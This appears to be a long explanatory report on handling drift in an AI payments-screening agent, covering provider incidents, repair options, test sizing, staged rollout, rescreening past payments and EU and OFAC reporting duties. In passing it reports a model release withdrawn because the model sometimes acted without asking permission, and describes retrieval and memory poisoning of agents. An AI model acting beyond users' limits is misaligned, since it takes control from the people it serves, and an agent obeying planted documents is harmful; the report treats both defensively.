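In August 2025, Anthropic at first sent only 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

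A replay test could easily have missed this. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server, a replay of 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of never reaching one.

A workaround for another fault had been hiding the compiler bug. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 because the most probable token was sometimes dropped, and removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the cause. The deeper bug it had hidden appeared or vanished depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. That was sensible, since the reversal had little downside and waiting for proof might have prolonged the harm.

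Reversing a change for one product can leave others broken. According to a notice quoted by Willison, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours before Anthropic rolled back the software that runs it. The dates match those of the stray-token fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. On 12 September, Anthropic posted a notice in *Model output quality* (2025) adding Opus 3 to the models with the second issue, and ten minutes later it posted another saying it had found the root causes. Once engineers find a fault in one agent, they should check every other agent that received the same release.

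In 2026, Anthropic's tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. Two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from staff, and the faulty change had already passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. Finding the cause took more than a week. The length instructions had also gone through several weeks of testing without showing any harm. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop.

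Both accounts come from the provider, but they are unflattering enough to be useful. In each case, users noticed the problem before the provider's tests detected it. The payments company can't rely on users to report problems in this way, because nobody complains when the agent misses something.

### Silent changes by the provider

Customers of a hosted model can't keep a copy of it, so when they replay "last month's agent", they run last month's prompt on whatever model the provider serves today. If the provider has changed the model for the worse, both versions of the agent fail in both formats, as in the last row of the table of patterns. Outputs saved before the trouble can confirm that the answers to the same prompts have changed.

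The nearly tied prompts described earlier are more sensitive, but the company has to prepare them in advance. Chauvin and colleagues used up to five such prompts for each endpoint and recorded 50 answers to each as a reference, which cost less than half a US cent per endpoint. They found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Engineers can't tell from the test whether the model or the hardware is new, so they still have to ask the provider.

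The provider may not yet know whether it has a problem. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, listed three affected services. Eight minutes after posting it, OpenAI had said only that it was investigating a potential issue. An early notice like this supports a suspicion that the provider has a problem, but a clear status page doesn't rule one out.

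Some silent changes are deliberate. Infobae reports that after launching Fable 5, Anthropic restricted certain requests about language-model research to stop competitors from using the model to build rival systems. The restrictions could alter an answer without the user knowing why. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June 2026, two days after introducing them, and admitted that it should have told users. In three incidents in 2025, X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

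### Attacks that look like drift

An attacker can also make an agent's answers worse. Dehghantanha (2026) notes in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, that documents planted in a collection the agent searches can corrupt its answers silently and after a delay. Responders can also mistake an internal fault for an attack, as when Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack but the cause was their own faulty file.

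The pattern of errors helps to distinguish a software fault from an attack. A program that loses addresses does so for every payee in the new format, while an attacker usually wants a particular payment to go through. If most of the payments the agent missed go to one account or share an odd phrase, the engineers should call the security team. They can also replay the cases with a clean copy of the retrieved documents. If the errors disappear, someone should find out who changed the originals.

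Finding an innocent cause doesn't rule out fraud, because a fraudster may have noticed the same fault and started using the new format on purpose. Engineers who use an AI tool to read suspicious records should run it in an isolated environment. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target these tools too.

### Comparing repairs

The times below are rough estimates for the payments company, including basic tests.

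| Repair | Time | Main risk | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert new inputs to the old form | Hours | The conversion loses or invents details | The agent still can't read the new form itself |
| Edit the prompt or its examples | Hours | Other cases get worse | Information missing from the prompt |
| Reset thresholds | Under an hour | More false holds, including in the old format | Good and bad payments with the same scores |
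| Retrain | Days or weeks | The model forgets old cases or learns wrong labels | The next input change |
| Change the model | Days | New and unfamiliar weaknesses | Faults in the programs around it |
| Roll back | Minutes | Old faults return | Changes outside the company |

Conversion is the obvious repair for the missing addresses. A short program can join the street, building number, postcode, town and country into the single line that the prompt requires. The other repairs would mostly fail. A new threshold wouldn't restore the addresses, a better model would apply the same rule and give the same wrong answer, and retraining might teach the model to guess from the name alone.

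Until the conversion works, engineers could add the instruction described earlier, to hold any payment with a similar name and no address. The company should keep that instruction afterward in case another program loses the address.

Other faults call for different repairs. If a new format lowers every similarity score by eight points, setting a new threshold for that format is enough. If customers begin to write their names in an unfamiliar script and the agent can't tell those names apart, the company may need to retrain or replace the model.

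A new model can improve at the task while getting worse at something else the company relies on. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dropped a planned October release after internal tests. The model had improved at completing complex tasks, but it was worse at staying within users' limits and sometimes continued without asking permission. Testing only name matching would not have revealed these problems.

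Lamaakal and colleagues propose a controller that chooses the repair. It uses changes in the inputs, the model's uncertainty and its calibration to estimate whether there is covariate shift, concept drift, a problem confined to one subgroup, or no drift. The controller may apply minor repairs such as recalibration while the error bound described earlier stays below its limit. Above the limit, it hands decisions to people and moves to a rollback or retraining, with a minimum wait before it can repeat either.

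In tests on two image collections and an artificial data stream, the controller almost never let the agent run unrestricted when its error rate exceeded the permitted level. But none of the controller's four categories describes a program that drops addresses, so it could correctly restrict the payments agent and then retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it.

### When a rollback works

Anthropic's rollback stopped the stray tokens because the faulty setting was part of its own release. But a rollback can't undo a change made outside the company, such as the banks' move to structured addresses.

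The replay test shows in advance whether a rollback will help, through the old agent's result on the new format, which is the combination the company would be running afterwards. If the old agent misses 5 in 100, a rollback solves the problem for now. If it misses 75, a rollback is useless, and if it misses 30, a rollback only reduces the harm while engineers work on the rest.

Sometimes the company can roll back the inputs. If someone in another department reworded the form so that every payment request begins "As confirmed", restoring the old form is quicker and safer than teaching the agent to ignore the phrase.

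AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends testing rollbacks every quarter and triggering them automatically when quality falls below a set threshold after a release. It also recommends stricter approval for riskier changes. Minor changes to prompt wording need only automated tests, while structural prompt changes also need a colleague's review. A change of model or an increase in autonomy needs approval from the technical lead and the business owner.

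The first category is too lenient for an agent that approves payments. Anthropic's length instructions were two short sentences and had seemed harmless after weeks of testing. Nobody can reliably tell whether an edit is harmless by reading it, so a colleague should review every change to the payments agent's prompt.

### Tests before the agent returns

Before the repaired agent handles real payments, it has to pass tests on new-format cases it should hold. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the company needs enough cases that an agent missing 10% would pass at most 5% of the time:

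no misses in 29 cases: 0.9²⁹ = 0.047

at most one miss in 46 cases: 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.048

To show that the rate is below 5% takes 59 cases without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.049.

These tests are short, but a good agent often fails them. The payments agent missed 5% of bad requests even when nothing was wrong.

| Cases | Misses allowed | Miss rate shown to be below | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 5% |
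|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 10% | 75% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 10% | 92% | 32% |
| 200 | 12 | 10% | Almost 100% | 80% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% | 5% |

An agent restored to its normal 5% miss rate would fail the 29-case test about three times in four, and the engineers might then keep changing an agent that already worked. With 200 cases and up to 12 misses allowed, the restored agent would pass 80% of the time, while an agent that misses 10% would pass only about 3% of the time. Running 200 stored cases takes minutes, so the company has little reason to choose the smaller test unless it has few suitable cases.

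Repeating a failed test weakens it. If engineers make five small edits that change nothing and run 29 fresh cases after each, an agent that misses 10% of cases has a 21% chance of completing at least one run without a miss. Reusing the same cases is worse, because the engineers may fit the prompt to them. They should use one set of cases while making repairs and keep another for the final test.

The test cases must also be hard enough that the broken agent would fail. It still holds payments to payees whose names exactly match a listed name, so it would pass a test made up of such cases. Most of the 200 should have variant spellings of listed names, start as original payment messages and involve many different firms.

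The company then has to check that the repair broke nothing else. It can run another 200 bad payments in the old format under the same rule, including any that caused earlier incidents. That might catch a repair that removes an old workaround, as happened at Anthropic. The false-hold rate is easier to measure because legitimate payments are plentiful. In a sample of 3,000, a measured rate of 2% is accurate to within about half a percentage point.

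### Returning control in stages

The next step is shadow running, in which the repaired agent receives copies of live payments and records its decisions while staff continue to make the real ones. The agent must not have credentials for the bank connection, or the company could pay people twice.

If staff review 500 payments a day, only two or three will be bad, so seeing 30 bad ones would take nearly two weeks. Shadow running is more useful for finding surprises among ordinary payments. Someone should examine every disagreement between the agent and the staff, and some will turn out to be staff errors.

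The agent can then take over a growing share of the new format.

| Stage | New-format payments it decides per day | Misses a day if the repair works | Misses a day if the repair failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of traffic | 100 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 25% of traffic | 500 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| All traffic | 2,000 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Giving the repaired agent a small share of payments limits the harm, but several days at 5% with no reported problems are almost no evidence that the repair works. At that share, even a broken agent would approve only one bad payment every two or three days, and probably nobody would notice. The company has to use seeded cases to measure misses, and it can keep these at 50 a day in the new format whatever share the agent handles. Real traffic tests other things, such as whether the new conversion program keeps up at busy times.

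The company should choose the 5% at random from payments below a low limit, such as 5,000 euros. If staff picked simple cases by hand, the results wouldn't apply to the other payments. The company can raise the limit after the agent has handled all payments below it for about a week.

After its 2026 incident, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out changes that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a set time before it spreads further. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval at the main steps. For the payments agent, the head of payments could approve each increase, while the circuit breaker can reverse one without approval.

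### The backlog on reopening

Reopening also releases the payments that have been waiting. If the company held payments in the new format for three days and staff couldn't keep up, about 4,650 are in the queue, including roughly 23 bad ones. The agent could work through them in an afternoon, so if the repair had failed, the agent would approve about 17 of the bad ones before anyone had time to react.

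The queued payments would also set off a false alarm in the monitoring. At the normal rate, they would produce about 115 holds on top of the usual 99 a day, taking the total well above the control chart's upper limit of 129. The company should count the backlog separately so that staff don't dismiss a real alarm as a side effect of reopening.

Releasing the queue gradually is safer, starting only after the agent has handled live traffic well. At 1,000 payments a day, this takes about five days. Wages and rent should go first, and staff can review the most urgent payments by hand before the agent returns. The agent must check each payment against the current sanctions list, not the one from the day the payment arrived. The company also has to ask whether customers still want the payments, since some will have cancelled the order or paid another way. Payments that the agent wrongly approved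 before the hold are not in this queue, so the company has to find them separately.

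## Correcting past decisions and informing those affected

The repaired agent may now handle new payments well, but the company has already paid firms on the sanctions list. To find those payments, it has to work out when the errors began and ended, then redo the decisions from that period. Some authorities may expect a report before this review is finished.

### When the errors began and ended

The first altered input, the first wrong answer and containment often happen at different times. Suppose half the payments company's traffic switches to the new address format at the start of a Monday, and the company orders a hold at the end of Saturday, six days later. The agent misses 7.5 bad payments a day in that format, so the first miss comes, on average, about three hours after the switch.

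The gap can be much longer when a change starts small. Suppose one bank tried out the new format for the ten days before Monday, sending 20 payments a day. About one of those 200 payments would be bad, and there is a 53% chance that the agent had already approved a bad one, which a review starting from Monday would miss.

The company should start its review at the first altered input, even if that covers more than the true exposure window, because nobody can date the first wrong answer without reviewing the early decisions. Engineers can find the first altered input by searching the saved records for the fault, in this case a prompt with no address where the original message had one. If the cause was a reworded form, no field is missing, so they have to ask the people who edit the form when they changed it. The start date may still change, as it did for Cloudflare's faulty bot rules.

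The errors can also continue after the hold order, because payments the agent approved on Saturday may not leave until the bank opens on Monday. The company should take the end date from the record of outgoing payments.

### Why a random sample finds so little

The agent made 24,000 decisions in six days. About 48 were misses, 45 of them in the new format. Each day the agent approved about 200 payees whose names resembled a listed one, and all the misses were among these.

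| Group to review | Payments | Misses among them | Staff time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 24,000 | 48 | 1,200 hours |
| Approved, new format | About 11,750 | 45 | Nearly 590 hours |
| Approved, either format, name similar to a listed one | 1,200 | 48 | 60 hours |
| Approved, new format, name similar to a listed one | About 620 | 45 | 31 hours |

A manager who sees the figure of 590 hours may suggest checking a random 300 of the 11,750 payments instead. That takes 15 hours, but the sample would contain only 1.1 misses on average, and might well contain none:

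(1 − 300 / 11,750)⁴⁵ ≈ 0.31

A sample with no misses is therefore weak evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only totals above about 115 misses, over twice the real number of 45. If the sample contains one miss, the company knows it has a problem but still has to find the other 44.

Staff would have to check about 760 random payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, which would take 38 hours. They could read every new-format payment to a payee with a similar name in less time.

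The three misses in the old format are the agent's ordinary errors, unrelated to the new addresses. But a payment to a sanctioned firm is a violation whatever caused it, so the extra 29 hours for the old format are probably worthwhile.

### Rescreening with a second method

The drifted agent can't check its own work, because it would get the same incomplete prompts. The company needs a method that uses the original messages.

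Fuzzy matching can select the payees whose names resemble listed names. Comparing 11,750 payees with a list of 20,000 names takes 235 million comparisons. At the speeds Allen and Hatfield measured, a fuzzy method would take a little over an hour, while a language model making the comparisons one at a time would take more than three years. After fuzzy matching, the language model could compare the 620 selected payees with their closest listed names in about five minutes.

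Once the repaired agent has passed its tests, it can do this second step. It still misses 5% of bad payments, which is three of the 60 that arrived in the new format, so it would find about 42 of the 45 that were missed earlier. Staff should also read the 620 payments, without seeing the agent's answers. About one in 14 of these is bad, so the task is less monotonous than reviewing ordinary traffic.

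Two separate searches also give an estimate of how many misses remain. Suppose the agent finds 42 misses, staff find 36, and 34 are on both lists. Staff found 34 of the agent's 42, or 81%. If they found the same share of all the misses, the total is:

36 × 42 / 34 ≈ 44.5

The two lists together contain 44 payments, so there should be few left to find. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals and assumes that the searches are independent. But both searches tend to miss difficult names, so the real total is probably somewhat higher than the estimate.

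Nobody reads the 11,000 or so payments that the first selection leaves out, so any matches it misses would go uncorrected. In Huyut's test, fuzzy matching missed many Arabic names in Turkish spelling, and payments to people with such names would be among those left out. The company can test its selection by adding 100 invented payments whose payees are listed firms and people, with names in the spellings and scripts its customers use. If the selection picks up only 70, the company needs another method, such as embeddings, before relying on the result.

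The company also needs the sanctions list from the day of the payment to determine whether the approval was wrong at the time. It needs today's list to determine whether it must freeze any money it still holds.

### Which decisions come first

The company should begin with payments that have not gone out yet, such as Saturday's, which probably include seven or eight bad ones. It should then turn to payees who are due to receive more money, because each new payment adds a violation. After that, staff can work down from the largest amounts. This order is better than working by date from Monday, because the company can do least about the oldest payments.

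The Coalition for Secure AI ranks whole incidents by severity, how far the harm reaches and exposure to regulators. For individual decisions, the chance of still preventing harm matters at least as much.

If the drift made the agent refuse legitimate requests, staff should first redo decisions for the people a delay would harm most. Someone without wages or a benefit payment needs a new decision before a firm does if its supplier will accept payment next week.

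### What the company can undo

| Past decision | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payment approved but not sent | Stop it | Little |
| Bad payment sent | Ask the payee's bank to return it | The violation, and money the payee has already moved |
| Refund paid by mistake | Ask for it back or write it off | The cost of collection |
| Access granted | Revoke it, end open sessions, replace passwords and keys | Whatever the person read or copied |
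| Legitimate payment held | Release it | Late fees and missed deadlines |
| Person refused | Decide again, with effect from the original date | What the person went without in the meantime |

A payment to a sanctioned firm is unusual because the company may not be allowed to return recovered money to its customer and may have to freeze it instead. Legal staff should therefore decide before anyone issues a refund. Every team that can move the money also has to know why it is frozen, something TD Bank's fraud team did not know.

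Small mistaken refunds may not be worth recovering. If the average refund is 40 euros, half the customers repay when asked, and each request costs 25 euros in staff time, the company spends 25 euros per request to recover an average of 20. It would do better to write the refunds off, unless a few large ones or signs of fraud justify further review.

Revoking access ends only the access the agent granted. The person who received it may have used it to create another account or copy a key, so someone has to read the access logs from the first login onwards. A similar problem arises when an agent approves a command that then starts other jobs.

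Complaints will identify only some of the people who were wrongly refused, because others will have given up or gone elsewhere. The company should therefore reassess every refusal that the fault could have affected and contact those people without waiting for them to complain. Compensation might cover bank charges and late fees, and the company should remove any warning that the refusal left on their file.

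In the payments example, the emergency hold, not the drift, caused the extra false holds, delaying nearly 2,000 legitimate payments a day. The customers whose payments were delayed also deserve an explanation, even though the hold was the right decision.

### Records and memory that later decisions used

A wrong approval can lead to more wrong payments later. Suppose the payments system marks a payee as known after the first successful payment, and known payees no longer need a person's approval. If the agent wrongly approves a payment to a listed firm on Tuesday, the firm is a known payee by Wednesday and remains one after engineers repair the address fault. The company therefore has to search for later payments to every payee that received a wrongly approved payment, including those made after the exposure window closed.

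Correcting past decisions is harder when an agent learns from its own work. It may save notes, turn successful cases into reusable procedures or add past decisions to the examples in its prompts. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers on such agents and related systems. Much of that research covers which information an agent stores, when the agent uses it, and how to stop an immediate harm. They found little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad entry, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

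They also observe that it is easier to show that a bad memory entry can cause harm than to show that a repair worked. One successful attack is enough to demonstrate the harm, but to confirm the repair, engineers have to check every place where the entry, or something made from it, could affect a later decision.

This is manageable only if each record carries the number of the decision that created it. The company can then go through the following steps:

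1. Suspend every known-payee mark, note and example that came from an approval in the affected period.
2. Find whatever the system made from them, such as summaries, search indexes and training data.
3. Restore the entries whose decisions pass the new review, and rebuild the summaries and indexes from those.
4. Run the old failures through the agent again, both now and after it has been learning for a few weeks.

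Deleting only the 45 wrong approvals from the agent's memory would miss a summary such as "payees with no address are usually safe", which the agent might have based on both those approvals and hundreds of correct ones. If the records don't show where an entry came from, it is safer to restore the memory from before the first altered input, although the agent also loses anything useful it has learned since.

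### Reporting duties and deadlines

Several laws may apply to the same drift. The AI Act deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The other rows come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and from OFAC's enforcement rules.

| Rules | What triggers them | Deadline | The payments agent's drift |
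|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not covered |
| DORA | A major incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 after awareness; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report a month after the update | Probably covered |
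| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach | 72 hours after awareness | Probably not covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision about a person, made solely by automated means | One month to answer a request, which the company can extend by two | Covers some refusals, but not payments to firms |
| OFAC | A possible sanctions violation | None for voluntary disclosure, but it must come before an agency finds out | Covered if US sanctions law applies |

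No row requires an attacker, except that an Article 33 breach has to involve a failure of security, which can be accidental.

### The AI Act

Article 72 is the part of the AI Act that best fits drift, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act's text from before the 2026 amendments. A provider that followed Article 72 properly would be looking for drift before anyone reported harm.

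But neither Article 72 nor Article 73 has much effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed chapter, but they apply only to the high-risk systems that chapter defines, so in practice they take effect on the same dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for providers.

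The Act also exempts systems in use before the relevant date until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Drift after an input change does not change a system's design, so a private company's older high-risk agent could get much worse in 2028 without any duty to report it. A repair that significantly changes the agent's design could bring it under the Act.

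The payments agent may never count as high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems used to combat money laundering and terrorist financing from the credit-scoring category unless they also assess creditworthiness. The passage doesn't mention sanctions screening, but the same reasoning should apply.

A similar agent at a benefits office would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes in that category a system that flags applications for fraud checks, even if a case handler then makes the decision. A system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement is outside the category.

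Even with a high-risk system, most misclassifications are not serious incidents. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance would limit reports of fundamental rights infringements to cases of significant, large-scale interference. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. A benefits agent that began refusing people with Arabic names after a change in how those names were spelled could therefore qualify. Under the AI Act, financial firms that already report incidents under DORA would report only infringements of fundamental rights.

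The draft gives deployers, the organisations that use a system, 24 hours to tell its provider about a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which helps because a review of past decisions can easily take longer than the deadline.

Article 73 also forbids providers from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless they tell the authorities first. The draft mentions software updates and configuration changes. The company can still hold payments immediately, and engineers can work on a copy of the system.

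The provider then has to carry out a risk assessment and take corrective action. The Article doesn't say whether that includes redoing past decisions.

### DORA and data protection

DORA has applied to banks, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. For payment firms, it covers unplanned events that harm payment data or payment services, whether or not information technology caused them. Losing addresses between the message and the prompt arguably harms the integrity of payment data. The reworded form, which led the agent to infer consent that had not been given, would be covered only if it counted as harm to the service.

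An incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of the thresholds in Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1772. Four of those thresholds are relevant here.

| Threshold | The payments agent |
|---|---|
| Lasts more than 24 hours | Yes, six days |
| Affects more than 10% of normal daily transactions | Yes if every payment with a lost address counts; no if only misses count |
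| Costs more than 100,000 euros | Perhaps: 48 misses at 5,000 euros come to 240,000, but part of that is penalties, which the regulation doesn't list as a cost |
| Leaves the firm unable, or probably unable, to meet regulatory requirements | Probably, because it paid sanctioned firms |

The incident's duration and the failure to meet legal requirements would be enough to require a report under DORA. The company would have to send its first notice within a day of becoming aware of the incident. At that point, it may know that addresses are missing but not how many bad payments went out. A shop whose refund agent drifted in the same way would have no such duty, because DORA doesn't cover shops.

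The GDPR defines a data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, so a wrong classification alone is not a breach. If an agent gives a stranger access to customers' files, the company probably has a breach to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the reporting duty to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so companies should check which rules apply.

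Article 22 protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand a human review, give their side and contest the result. These rights help someone an agent wrongly refused only if they know about the refusal. The Article does not protect firms, and nobody is likely to contest a payment that went through. If staff really decide each held payment, the Article may not apply.

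### Voluntary disclosure to OFAC

OFAC can penalise a company that didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned firm, even if drift caused the mistake. Its rules apply to American companies and can apply to foreign ones, for example when a payment in dollars passes through a US bank. OFAC's *Appendix A to Part 501* defines an apparent violation as an actual or possible violation, so the company can disclose the fault before it has confirmed every case the agent missed.

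According to its disclosure page, OFAC treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor and reduces the base penalty by up to half. If all 48 misses were payments of $8,000 and OFAC didn't consider the case egregious, its guidelines would set a base penalty of $10,000 per payment without disclosure, or $480,000 in total. With disclosure, the base penalty would be half the value of each payment, or $192,000 in total. OFAC then adjusts the amount for other factors and may decide to take no action.

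Waiting is risky because the misses share a cause. According to OFAC (2011), a disclosure earns the discount only if it comes before, or at the same time as, an agency discovers the violation or a substantially similar one, including any from the same series or pattern. If an agency finds one of the 48 payments first, the company could lose the discount on all of them. It can also lose the discount if another bank blocks one of the payments and reports it, as US banks must do within ten business days. OFAC (2017) still generally credits late disclosure as cooperation.

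A sensible plan is to send a short first notice once the company has confirmed the fault and found a few misses, then a full report when the rescreening is complete. The report has to be accurate, because the company can also lose its credit by giving false or materially incomplete information.

### Telling the people affected

In the Coalition for Secure AI's example table of roles, legal staff are accountable for external communications, and communications staff write and send them. The framework recommends preparing templates in advance. A template for drift should include space for which decision was wrong, what the new decision is and who made it, because an ordinary outage notice omits these facts.

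A customer whose wages are delayed needs to know that the money is on its way, how to claim back any charges and whom to call, so a message such as "We experienced a technical issue" is not enough. If the company passed a wrong warning about a person to a bank or another firm, the GDPR generally requires it to send that recipient the correction too. DORA requires financial firms to inform clients without undue delay when a major incident affects the clients' financial interests.

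Sanctioned payees are an exception. An early message could prompt them to move the money, and anti-money-laundering laws may forbid the company from revealing that it has reported a suspicion. Legal staff should approve any contact with them. The customer who sent the payment will probably ask what happened, so staff need an agreed answer before the first call.
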